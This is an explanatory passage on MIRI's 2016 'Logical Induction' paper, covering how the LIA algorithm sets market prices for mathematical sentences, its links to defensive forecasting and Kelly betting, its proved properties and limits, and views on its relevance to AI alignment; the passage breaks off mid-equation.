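The algorithm, which Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA, has three parts. The first, MarketMaker, takes one trader's strategy for the day and finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

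Finding a price the trader can't exploit is simple when there is only one sentence. The number of shares the trader orders varies continuously with the price, so if it buys at some prices and sells at others, there is a price in between at which it orders nothing. If it buys at every price, a price of $1 works, because nobody can profit by paying $1 for a share that pays at most $1. If it sells at every price, a price of $0 works.

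With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of all the others, so MarketMaker cannot adjust the prices one at a time. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem instead. If a strategy involves k sentences, their possible prices form a k-dimensional cube with sides from 0 to 1. Brouwer's theorem states that any continuous rule that sends each point of such a cube to a point in the cube leaves at least one point where it is.

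The rule here takes each sentence's price, adds the number of shares that the trader would buy at the current prices, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered))

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that adding a price to a number of shares is odd, but it works. At prices that the rule leaves unchanged, the trader either orders no shares of a sentence, buys them at $1, or sells them at $0. This is because the rule would raise the price of a sentence the trader buys, unless it is already $1, and lower the price of one the trader sells, unless it is already $0. The trader therefore cannot profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

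Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a point exists but gives no method for finding it, and the exact prices may not be rational numbers. MarketMaker therefore searches for an approximation. On day n it looks for rational prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from the day's order in every possible world. This limit is 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and so on. With k sentences there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of true and false to check. The trader's gain in each combination depends continuously on the prices, and at the exact fixed point no gain is above zero. All prices close enough to that point therefore pass the test, and some of them are rational. MarketMaker tests rational prices one set after another, so it eventually finds a set that passes.

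If MarketMaker sets prices against the same trader every day, the trader's total gain is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to $1, so that trader can never exploit the market. MarketMaker doesn't need the deductive process for this, because the bound holds in every world, including inconsistent ones. The remaining problem is that the criterion requires protection against infinitely many traders at once.

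### Budgeter and TradingFirm: all traders in one

Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by combining all efficiently computable traders into one, TradingFirm, which exploits a market if any of them does. MarketMaker then has only one opponent. Oscar Cunningham, in a comment on Yuan's post, calls the combined trader a "super-bookie".

Budgeter, the second part of LIA, takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and produces a version of the trader that can never be more than b dollars down in any plausible world. Without this limit, adding up the traders' orders would not work, because a reckless trader with unlimited losses could wipe out the gains of a good one.

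Each day, Budgeter calculates what the trader has left in every plausible world, which is b plus its gains or minus its losses so far in that world. If the day's order would lose more than that in any of these worlds, Budgeter shrinks the whole order until the trader can cover the loss in all of them. For example, a trader with a budget of $1 whose first order is for four shares at 50 cents gets only two. If the original trader's losses would have reached b in some plausible world on an earlier day, Budgeter permanently stops the budgeted version from trading.

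The trader that buys "1+1=2" every day for 50 cents shows how much the size of the budget matters. With $5, it is down by at most $4.50 before the proof arrives on day 10, so Budgeter never interferes and the trader's gains are unlimited. With $4, it reaches its limit when it buys the eighth share, and Budgeter permanently stops it from trading. Those eight shares are eventually worth $8, so its profit never exceeds $4.

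Since nobody can tell in advance how large a budget a good trader will need, TradingFirm includes every trader with every whole-dollar budget. To list the traders, it pairs each possible program with each polynomial. On day n it runs each program for the number of steps its polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trades that day. This list includes every efficiently computable trader.

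TradingFirm then gives the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ and adds up the weighted orders of all the copies. The weights add up to 1. Since each copy can lose at most its budget, TradingFirm can never lose more than the sum of b × 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ over all k and b, which is $2.

A computer can calculate this infinite sum in finite time. Trader k does not start until day k, so only n traders are active on day n. Each still has infinitely many copies with different budgets, but TradingFirm can calculate a limit on the number of shares these traders could have traded by then, whatever the prices. Budgets above that limit make no difference yet, so all of a trader's copies with larger budgets place the same order, and TradingFirm can add up their weights in one step.

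LIA uses the deductive process in Budgeter to determine which worlds are still plausible. In the example, the proof of "1+1=2" rules out the worlds in which the trader with $5 has lost money, just before those losses would have reached the trader's limit. Proofs can also rule out the worlds in which a bad trader might still recover.

### Why no trader can exploit the result

LIA runs the same two steps each day:

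1. TradingFirm uses the earlier prices to write out its strategy for the day, with the new prices left as variables.
2. MarketMaker finds prices at which this strategy gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. These are the reasoner's probabilities for day n.

The proof that LIA meets the criterion is by contradiction. Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploits these prices, and let k be its position in TradingFirm's list. TradingFirm leaves out the trader's orders before day k, but these finitely many orders change the trader's net worth by only a limited amount, so the trader still exploits the market without them.

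An exploiting trader's possible losses are always less than some whole number b. Budgeter therefore never changes the copy with budget b, so this copy also exploits the market. TradingFirm holds a fixed fraction of that copy, 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾, and all the other copies together can cost it at most $2. Because the copy's possible gains are unlimited, a fixed fraction of them minus $2 is also unlimited, so TradingFirm exploits the market too.

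But MarketMaker sets the prices so that TradingFirm's total gain stays below $1 in every world. This is a contradiction, so no efficiently computable trader exploits LIA's prices, and the theorem follows.

The argument also shows that the copy of trader k with budget b can never be ahead by more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars, because TradingFirm gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2. For the twentieth trader with a $1 budget, the limit is about $6.3 million. The criterion requires only that a limit exist, so a trader far down the list may profit from a mistake in the prices for a very long time before the market has to correct it.

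### Working out one price

Let p be the price in dollars of a single sentence φ. Suppose the first trader in the list orders 0.9 − p shares, so it buys when the price is below 90 cents and sells when it is above. The second orders 0.3 − p shares. No other trader bets on φ, and neither trader is near its budget limits.

The copies of the first trader have weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. The copies of the second have half as much weight each, 1/4 in total. TradingFirm's order is therefore

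½ × (0.9 − p) + ¼ × (0.3 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p

and this is zero when p = 0.7. At 70 cents, the first trader buys 0.2 shares, which count as 0.1 after weighting. The second sells 0.4 shares, which also count as 0.1. The two orders cancel, so TradingFirm has no stake in whether φ is true. The price is an average of the traders' preferred prices of 90 and 30 cents, with the first counting twice as much.

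MarketMaker might not return exactly 70 cents. On day 2, it accepts any price at which TradingFirm gains at most 25 cents, which here means any price from 26 cents to $1. On day 10, the limit is about a tenth of a cent, so the price must be between about 69.6 and 70.2 cents.

The same example can show how a market learns. Suppose the two traders place these orders on a long series of similar sentences, all of which the deductive process soon proves. At 70 cents, the second trader loses 12 cents on each sentence, since it sells 0.4 shares for 28 cents and later owes 40 cents. After about nine sentences it has lost $1, and Budgeter stops the trader's $1 copy, the one with the smallest budget. The second trader's total weight falls from 1/4 to 1/8, and the price rises to 78 cents. When the $2 copy stops too, the price rises to about 83 cents. It keeps rising towards 90 cents as the second trader's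 remaining copies run out of money.

LIA does not need to identify which trader is more accurate about the sentences, because a trader that is wrong loses its budget and, with it, its influence. The list contains every efficient strategy, including many that would buy at more than 90 cents, so the price goes above that level.

### What earlier forecasting methods had already shown

Much of this machinery predates 2016. TradingFirm consults every program on a list, giving less and less weight to those further down, an approach that comes from Solomonoff. Garrabrant and colleagues also credit work on betting markets as learning algorithms, in particular *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012).

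A Kelly bettor stakes whatever fraction of its wealth maximises its expected long-run growth rate. The 2012 paper shows that in a market of such bettors, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by their wealth. Suppose two bettors start with equal wealth, and one believes that each event in a series has a 90% chance of happening while the other believes the chance is 30%. A contract that pays $1 if the first event happens then costs 60 cents. If it happens, the first bettor's wealth grows by half and the second's shrinks by half, so the first now has three quarters of the money and the next contract costs 75 cents. Someone who started out thinking the two bettors were equally likely to be right, and updated using Bayes' theorem, would also give the second event a 75% chance. Over time, the market's predictions are guaranteed to be nearly as accurate as those of its best participant.

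MarketMaker's central idea, choosing a forecast after seeing how someone will bet against it, also had a precedent. In 2005 Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, described a game in which a sceptic announces how much to bet on an event at each possible probability, as a continuous function. The forecaster then announces a probability before the outcome is known. They proved that the forecaster can always prevent the sceptic's capital from growing, using the same argument that works for MarketMaker. The forecaster chooses a probability at which the sceptic does not bet, or 1 if the sceptic always bets on the event, or 0 if the sceptic always bets against it.

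Vovk and colleagues also discussed a version of the paradoxical sentence χ, a sequence described by the statistician Philip Dawid in which the next event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below 50%. No method can forecast this sequence reliably in the strict sense, since every event with a forecast below 50% happens and no other event does. Defensive forecasts approach 50%, and a sceptic whose bets vary continuously with the forecast cannot profit from the difference between forecasts slightly below 50% and slightly above it.

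A computer that forecasts one event at a time can find the right forecast quickly. Vovk and colleagues repeatedly halved the interval from 0 to 1 and kept the half containing a forecast at which the sceptic's bet is zero. Ten halvings were enough for their experiments. They tried the method on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of a standard rule based on the share of ones so far. When the zeros began, the forecasts fell fairly quickly.

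*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extended the theorem to forecasts with many components. The forecaster finds a point where the sceptic's bet is zero, or a point on the boundary where the bet pushes directly outwards. In a cube of prices, this means that for each price the sceptic places no order, buys at $1 or sells at $0, the same three situations as at MarketMaker's fixed point. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting (2007)* proved a more general form, and *Predictions as statements and decisions* traced the idea to an older lemma by Leonid Levin, which shows that for any given test of randomness there are probabilities that pass it.

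These papers also show that the quality of the forecasts depends on the bettors' strategies. If a sceptic tests only whether forecasts are right on average over the whole sequence, the forecaster can keep the sceptic from profiting with useless forecasts, by announcing only 0 and 1 and switching between them to cancel past errors. A more demanding sceptic forces better forecasts. Vovk and colleagues treated their theorem as a way to turn laws of probability into forecasting methods. If a law is expressed as a continuous betting strategy that profits when the law fails, defensive forecasting will produce forecasts that obey the law. Logical induction applies this approach to every efficiently computable strategy at once.

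Garrabrant and colleagues cite none of this work on defensive forecasting, so they may well have found the method independently. It was not widely known in machine learning, and *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, a tutorial by Perdomo and Recht (2025), still describes its techniques as "powerful and underappreciated".

### What was new

In Vovk and colleagues' game, the forecaster learns whether each event happened before making the next forecast, so every bet is settled immediately. A bet on a mathematical claim may stay open for an unknown time or never be settled. "Logical Induction" (2016) therefore had to value open bets in all plausible worlds and limit them with budgets that depend on what has been proved so far. It also had to set prices for logically related sentences, some of which are about the prices themselves.

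The change that Garrabrant and colleagues stress most is that their experts, called traders, don't have to predict anything. In Solomonoff's method, and in most methods that combine experts, each expert makes its own predictions. A trader sees the combined prices and can profit wherever they contradict each other, even if its program contains no information about which sentences are true.

One trader in "Logical Induction" compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of "not not φ", which is true exactly when φ is. Suppose the prices are 40 and 50 cents. The trader buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 1 cent whether φ is true or false. The strategy is the same whether φ is about prime numbers or the output of a program. If a difference of this size persisted, the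 trader would exploit the market. If the prices of φ and "not φ" add up to much less than $1, a trader can also profit by buying both, without knowing which is true.

Each of MIRI's two earlier algorithms could use only one kind of knowledge, either frequencies or logical relations. In a market, one trader can bet on the frequency of 7s among the digits of π while another compares the prices of related sentences. Neither trader needs the other's information, and the market has to set prices that neither can exploit.

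## What follows from the criterion and what does not

The logical induction criterion only limits how much traders can win, but it has many consequences for the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of them by supposing that a market's prices lack some desirable property, then describing an efficient trader that exploits the market because of this fault. Such a market is not a logical inductor. Nobody has to add the trader to the algorithm, because no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor.

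### Prices settle down

The simplest consequence is convergence. In any logical inductor, the price of each sentence φ approaches a limit, written P∞(φ).

Suppose that the price of φ never settles. Then there must be some gap that it keeps crossing. Say that it falls below 40 cents infinitely often and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader should obviously buy at the low prices and sell at the high ones, but its orders have to be continuous and its losses limited. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one share. If it holds h shares at the start of a day, it places the order

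(1 − h) × (buy signal) − h × (sell signal)

The buy signal is 0 when the price is 45 cents or more, rises steadily as the price falls, and reaches 1 at 40 cents. The sell signal is 0 up to 55 cents and reaches 1 at 60 cents. The trader buys enough to hold one full share whenever the price drops below 40 cents, and sells everything whenever the price rises above 60 cents.

The trader never pays more than 45 cents a share or sells for less than 55, so it gains at least 10 cents each time the price crosses the gap upwards. This happens infinitely often, so its gains have no limit. It never has more than 45 cents at risk, even in a world where φ is false. It is also efficient, since its strategy for day n consists of n copies of the same short rule. The trader therefore exploits the market, which contradicts the criterion, and the same argument works for any other gap.

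The limits are also coherent, meaning that they define a probability distribution over the complete theories consistent with the axioms. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy one share a day at a profit of about 5 cents. Or suppose that φ and ψ cannot both be true, but the price of "φ or ψ" settles 5 cents below the sum of the other two prices. Once the deductive process has ruled out both being true, a trader can buy one share of "φ or ψ" and sell one share each of φ and ψ every day. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps the 5 cents.

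Demski's 2012 method of assigning probabilities by sampling random sentences already produced probabilities that were coherent in the limit. The criterion's greater advance is that it also constrains prices before proofs are found.

### Patterns ahead of proofs

If a program can write out the nth theorem in a sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … in time polynomial in n, then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth theorem on day n, tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result provability induction. If the sentences are all refutable, the price tends to 0. The proofs may be far too long for the deductive process to have found any of them by day n.

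The trader behind this theorem buys φₙ when its price on day n is below, say, 95 cents, but never holds more than one share in total of sentences not yet proved. When a sentence is proved, the trader gains at least 5 cents a share and can use the money for another purchase. If the price were below 95 cents on infinitely many days, the trader's gains would grow without limit. Checking which sentences have been proved may take a long time, so the trader spends only a short time on it each day and treats a sentence as unproved until the check succeeds.

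Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof, and G. H. Hardy, who wanted the proofs. After Hardy has verified enough of Ramanujan's claims, he has good reason to believe the next one, even if each proof is longer than the last.

The other example in "Logical Induction" is a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no proof from the axioms covers all inputs at once. For any particular n, running the program on input n proves that the output is 0, 1 or 2. The run may take an enormous number of days, but writing the claim down takes almost no time. For all large enough n, a logical inductor therefore prices the claim about input n near $1 by day n.

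The result also covers sentences later in the sequence than φₙ on day n. A program that can quickly write out the whole sequence can also quickly write out every second member, so the price of φ₂ₙ on day n also tends to 1. The same is true of the n²th member, or the member at any other position given by a polynomial in n. A companion theorem shows that the prices also stay close to 1 afterwards.

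Provability induction does not apply to the separate claims "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2", since only one of them is true for each input. But the sum of their three prices on day n must tend to $1. If the sum kept falling to 95 cents, a trader could buy one share of each and wait for exactly one to pay $1. More generally, the prices come to satisfy any linear relation between truth values that a program can write out quickly. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true and nobody can tell which, the seven prices will add up to about $3. This covers everything required by inductive coherence, MIRI's definition from April 2016.

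### Frequencies and calibration

Claims about digits of π need a different kind of theorem, because a program can list the claims quickly but there may be no pattern in which ones are true. A trader has time to calculate the nth digit by day n, so Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit at position Ackermann(n, n) instead. The Ackermann function grows very fast. Its value is 61 at (3, 3), but at (4, 4) it has more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

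The test for whether such a sequence looks random uses rules that give each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to infinity. An efficient trader must be able to follow each rule, and the weights may depend continuously on the market's prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences converges to p under every such rule. In that case, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p.

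The proof uses a trader that buys whenever the price is clearly below p. The sizes of its purchases are a rule of this kind, so a fraction p of what it buys turns out to be true, and it paid less than p per share. If far digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" will therefore be close to 10 cents on day n. The theorem assumes this unpredictability. Much later, when the deductive process has worked out the digit, the price goes to $0 or $1.

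A logical inductor thus has both of the abilities that MIRI had previously achieved only with separate algorithms.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the claims it prices at 80 cents are true about 80% of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the share of true claims among those priced between a and b converges, it converges to a number from a to b. The condition is necessary because the share may never converge, even when every price is right. Suppose claims come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the claims in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on one unpredictable digit of π. The right price for every claim is 50 cents. But if the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of all the claims so far are true, and if the next cluster is false, the share drops to 10% or less. On most days, even a perfect forecaster would look badly calibrated. The theorem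 guarantees only that the share keeps returning to the right range.

A forecaster whose 80% claims come true too rarely can also easily fake good calibration by adding a few claims that are certain to be true to the group. A stronger theorem rules this out because it applies to every subsequence that an efficient trader could pick out, including ones defined by the prices. If the frequency of truth converges on any such subsequence, the average price converges to the same number. If a program can also work out whether each earlier claim was true before the next price is due, the average error tends to zero even when the frequency doesn't converge.

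### Sentences that the axioms leave open

If the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price went to 0, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, the next for 25 cents and so on, and acquire unlimited shares for a total of $1. Since the axioms never refute φ, this trader would exploit the market.

This property, non-dogmatism, applies only to the limit. On any given day, a logical inductor may assign probability 0 to an unproved sentence, and LIA does this for all but finitely many sentences. A market that meets the criterion would still meet it if someone changed every price on day 23 to 0.

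Simpler sentences keep more probability. If κ(φ) is, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, there is a constant C above zero such that

P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ))

for every φ that the axioms do not refute. A similar bound keeps the price of every unproved sentence below 1. The result extends to infinite sets of axioms. Consider a logical inductor that starts with only the rules of logic. It gives a positive probability to all the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, being true together, provided that they are consistent.

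These results make a comparison with Solomonoff's predictor possible. Add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, which the axioms never mention, and let each one stand for a bit of data. P∞ then gives a probability to every finite string of bits s. If M(s) is the probability from Solomonoff's method, then for some constant C above zero

P∞(s) ≥ C × M(s)

for every s. On a logarithmic scale, P∞ therefore does worse than Solomonoff's predictor by at most a fixed total amount, however long the data runs. The reverse is false, because no constant makes M keep up with P∞ on every string. The difference comes from data that encodes mathematics, since P∞, unlike Solomonoff's method, gives a positive probability to the axioms of arithmetic all being true together. No program can compute either P∞ or M exactly, but a logical inductor's daily prices are computable and converge to P∞.

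A logical inductor can also take on new axioms by conditioning, much as in ordinary probability theory. The probability of φ given ψ on day n is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 100%. The cap is needed because early prices can be inconsistent. For example, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 while ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200%. The conditional prices still form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ, so every theorem in this section applies to them. This also works for an infinite list of axioms that a program can write out quickly. A logical inductor that starts with no axioms and conditions on one more axiom of Peano arithmetic each day is a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic.

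### Is arithmetic consistent?

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes the consistency of Peano arithmetic a natural test. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, let the nth claim be that no proof of f(n) or fewer symbols derives a contradiction from the Peano axioms. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each of these claims is a theorem, since one could in principle check every proof up to that length. The claims are also quick to write down, so by provability induction the price of the nth claim on day n tends to $1 as n grows.

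An algorithm that assumed every theory was consistent until someone found a contradiction would do just as well on this test. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore add a second theorem. If a program can quickly write out a list of inconsistent theories, the price of "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n tends to $1, even if the shortest contradictions are much too long to find by then.

The axioms neither prove nor refute the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so by non-dogmatism its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. The axioms do not rule out "non-standard" numbers larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and such a number might encode a proof of a contradiction. No theorem that the deductive process releases will exclude this possibility. If the inductor became certain of consistency, it also could not condition on inconsistency. The inductor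 therefore gives almost full confidence to each finite check but never approaches certainty about all of them at once, which the criterion allows because it does not require full confidence in universal claims.

Suppose a program runs forever but the axioms cannot prove that it does. For every computable f, a logical inductor's price on day n for "it halts within f(n) steps" tends to zero as n grows, while its price for "it halts eventually" stays above zero.

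### A sentence about its own price

Since LIA is a program, arithmetic can express claims about its prices, and a logical inductor has to price these claims too. Its prices for them are nearly always accurate. If the price of φₙ on day n is between two bounds a and b, and not too close to either, then the price of "φₙ costs between a and b on day n" tends to $1 as n grows. If the price of φₙ is clearly outside the bounds, the price of this claim tends to $0. The required distance from the bounds can also shrink to zero as n grows.

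The exception near the bounds allows for paradoxical sentences. For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence meaning "The price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents," a version of the paradoxical sentence that made the continuity rule necessary. If the price were clearly below or clearly above 80 cents infinitely often, a trader could exploit it, so Pₙ(χₙ) converges to 80 cents.

Each χₙ is still either true or false, depending on whether its price is slightly below 80 cents, but continuous traders can't profit from such a tiny difference. The theorem on unbiased prices also applies, so the share of true sentences in the sequence keeps returning to 80%. MIRI describes the prices in the 50-cent version as moving pseudorandomly around 50 cents, so that no polynomial-time method can predict which side of 50 cents the next price will be on.

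Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns an extremely precise brain scanner. The friend asks you how likely it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, the claim becomes false, and if you become confident that you won't, it becomes true. The only stable response is a probability so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will read it as below 80%, though you think there is about an 80% chance that it will.

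### Trusting later beliefs

A reasoner that can describe its own prices can also have expectations about its future ones. Let f(n) be a day after day n that a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n). One theorem states that the difference between the price of φₙ on day n and that day's expected value of its price on day f(n) approaches zero as n grows. A logical inductor therefore never keeps pricing claims below what it expects their price to be later.

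In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues explain why a reasoner that satisfies this theorem may still not trust its future beliefs. Imagine a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 50%. It expects to find out tomorrow whether φ is true, and to respond by becoming certain of φ if φ is false and certain of "not φ" if φ is true. Its expected probability for φ tomorrow is still 50%, so it satisfies the theorem, but it believes that its beliefs about φ tomorrow will be completely wrong.

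Löb's theorem rules out the purely logical form of self-trust, in which a system proves "if I prove φ, then φ is true" for every φ. A version with probabilities would be

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) ≥ p) ≥ p

If the reasoner learns that it will later consider φ at least 95% likely, it should already consider φ at least 95% likely.

This version is too strong as well. Let χ be the sentence "My price on day f(n) will be below 80 cents." If the later price is 80 cents or more, χ is false, so the correct probability for χ under that condition is 0, but the formula requires at least 80%. Anyone who knows the exact later price can give χ a more accurate probability than that price does. Garrabrant and colleagues call the corresponding formula for logical inductors "false and undesirable".

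They solve the problem by replacing the sharp condition with a gradual one. Let w be a weight that is 0 if the later price of φₙ is p or less, rises in a straight line as the price increases from p to p + δ, and is 1 above that. Mathematicians call this a continuous indicator. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and let Eₙ be the expected value according to the prices on day n. The self-trust theorem states that

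Eₙ(1(φₙ) × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w)

up to an error that tends to zero as n grows. Both p and the width δ may change from day to day.

Dividing both sides by Eₙ(w) shows that the inductor now gives φₙ a probability of at least p over the cases in which the later price is above p, with borderline cases counting for less. This holds even if φₙ seems unlikely today.

The sentence χ shows why the theorem uses a gradual weight. On day n, the inductor assigns about a 20% probability to the later price being 80 cents or more. With a sharp condition, the right-hand side would be about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but the left-hand side would be 0 because χ is false whenever the later price is that high, so the inequality would fail. With the continuous indicator, the later price is so close to 80 cents that w has barely begun to rise. Both sides are then close to zero, and the theorem does not constrain χ.

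MIRI illustrates this with a claim φ, "I will later consider φ less than 50% likely." A logical inductor assigns φ a very low probability given that its later probability for φ is 50% or more, but a probability extremely close to 50% given that its later probability is extremely close to 50%.

Self-trust here means trust in the same inductor on a later day. The theorem does not cover a successor that runs a different program.

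### How long the guarantees take

All of these theorems are about limits. When prices approach the right values in a timely manner, then for any margin of error there is some day N after which the nth price on day n is always within that margin. The criterion does not restrict how large N can be. If the first billion days of a logical inductor's prices were replaced with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor, just as with day 23. The criterion alone therefore implies nothing about the prices on any particular day.

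A better algorithm might reach good prices sooner, but no algorithm can come with a general schedule. Suppose that for some logical inductor there were a computable function that took a sentence φ and a margin ε and returned a day after which, if φ is a theorem, its price always stays above 1 − ε. Then a program could decide whether any given φ is a theorem by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
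2. Look for a margin ε, and a day later than the scheduled one, on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less.

If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1 by non-dogmatism, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide whether φ is a theorem. No program can do this for every sentence of a system like Peano arithmetic, so no such schedule exists. This also rules out a general schedule for provability induction, because a sequence of theorems may repeat a single sentence forever.

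LIA is also extremely slow. Its exact running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and prices, which the 2016 paper leaves open. But even if MarketMaker had to set one day's prices for only 30 sentences, in whole cents, it would have more than 10⁶⁰ sets of prices to choose from, and testing a single set would mean checking about a billion ways of assigning true or false to the sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". They expect a trade-off between how long a logical inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days those prices take to converge, but leave measuring it to others.

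LIA is ahead of the proofs when time is counted in days, but its calculations for day n may take much longer than running the program whose output it is predicting. The prediction saves time only if the program is even slower than LIA. Such programs always exist, because provability induction holds however slow the program is, but they are far slower than anything people run.

### Twelve of the seventeen desiderata

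Besides being computable and safe in practice from Dutch books, LIA meets ten more desiderata, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove formal versions of them from the criterion:

- coherence in the limit and approximate coherence before it
- the right frequencies for unpredictable claims, and calibration
- non-dogmatism, for single sentences and for infinite sets of axioms
- predictions at least as good as Solomonoff's, given unlimited time
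- conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem
- knowledge of its own beliefs and trust in its later ones

"Logical Induction" presents the criterion's many consequences as evidence that it captures part of what good reasoning about mathematics is, just as the many consequences of the classical Dutch book condition support probability theory. The paper also acknowledges that people may disagree about how well LIA meets a requirement that it satisfies only in the limit, or with errors that shrink very slowly.

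LIA fails three of the desiderata. Its probability for a universal claim does not approach 1 as it checks more instances, which no computable method with coherent limits can achieve in general. It is too slow to use. It also cannot direct its computation toward particular questions. Someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture cannot make LIA concentrate on related sentences and has to wait while it assigns probabilities to everything else as well. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could allocate computing time, using a partly trained logical inductor to predict which facts are likely to be relevant, but they call the idea speculative.

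The remaining two cases are unclear. One concerns questions about impossible situations. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have mentioned certain unusual elliptic curves. Once the theorem is proved, any statement follows logically from the assumption that it is false. Before then, a logical inductor must give some probability to worlds in which the theorem is false, and the probabilities it gives to other statements in those worlds may well be sensible. But the limiting probability of those worlds is zero, so none of the theorems about conditional probabilities guarantees that they will be.

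The other unclear case is whether a new theory gets credit for explaining old facts. As a logical inductor includes more traders, it finds new patterns in facts it already had, which is a weak form of learning from old evidence. But it finds its "theories" by going through every efficient strategy, which explains little about how a scientist thinks of a good theory.

At the end of the 2016 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed taking a narrow subject and a set of very fast traders, and using a standard approximation method to look for nearly stable prices. One such method is gradient descent, which improves a guess in many small steps. They did not know whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns in practice, and finding out would require an experiment.

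## Three views of what the result shows

People who accept every theorem about logical inductors still disagree about what the result means for AI alignment. Several of its creators took it as evidence that mathematics can settle questions about AI that had seemed too vague to work on. Some funders and critics have thought that such theory, even when the mathematics is good, has little bearing on the AI systems people build. MIRI's researchers have also defended logical induction as a way to become less confused about reasoning, whether or not anyone uses the algorithm. A person can hold more than one of these views, and Soares has argued for two of them.

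### The case for the mathematical method

Andrew Critch's talks on the paper started from the practical problem of how to reason about a highly capable AI system before it exists. In their slides, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest assuming only that the system is good at what it does. If it is good at choosing actions, it will roughly obey rational choice theory, which models an agent as maximising expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If it is good at learning from evidence, it will roughly obey probability theory. The system must also use limited computing power to work out what its evidence implies, but for this the slides show only a row of question marks in place of a theory's name.

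A later slide fills the gap with logical induction and sets it beside the two older theories:

| Theory | Ideal reasoner | Conditions that suffice | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational choice theory | maximiser of expected utility | von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms | AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent |
| Probability theory | reasoner who updates by Bayes' theorem | axioms of probability | Solomonoff's predictor |
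| Logical uncertainty | logical inductor | unknown | LIA |

The "unknown" means that nobody had yet found a short list of axioms that would make a reasoner a logical inductor. But the new theory, like the older two, has a betting argument.

The case for the criterion, like the classical Dutch book argument, rests on how much follows from it. Calibration, self-trust and the other properties all follow from a criterion that refers to none of them, which suggests that the criterion is close to something fundamental. If Garrabrant and colleagues had instead built LIA to satisfy its twelve desiderata one at a time, its success would have shown only that the desiderata are compatible.

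Garrabrant and colleagues also thought it perhaps remarkable that LIA needs so little information. Suppose someone numbers the indivisible sentences of arithmetic and connects LIA to a program that proves theorems. LIA then receives only messages such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false". Nobody tells it what any sentence means, yet it develops accurate beliefs about all the claims of arithmetic. It does the same for set theory if connected to a set theory prover.

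In MIRI's announcement, Soares added that the theorems support intuitions people already had. Computer scientists know that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will halt, but in practice this rarely stops them from reasoning about programs. Logical inductors give a formal model of how both can be true. For example, provability induction implies that if a fast method can write out a family of halting programs, logical inductors come to assign high probability to those programs halting. Soares thought there was a good chance that the framework would make progress possible on questions in decision theory, game theory and the study of self-reference that had long seemed intractable. He was "cautiously optimistic" that it would help with alignment.

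None of this requires anyone to run LIA. Garrabrant and colleagues expected practical systems to use heuristics and approximations. They argued that such systems will be easier to make reliable if scientists can relate the approximations to an algorithm that provably behaves well.

Their example is a method that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling published in 2013 for training neural networks to infer hidden causes from data, such as the pose and lighting behind a photograph of a face. Exact Bayesian inference would give the probability of every possible set of causes, but it usually takes far too long. The method trains a network to produce an approximate answer instead, and it relies on an identity:

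log p(x) = L + D

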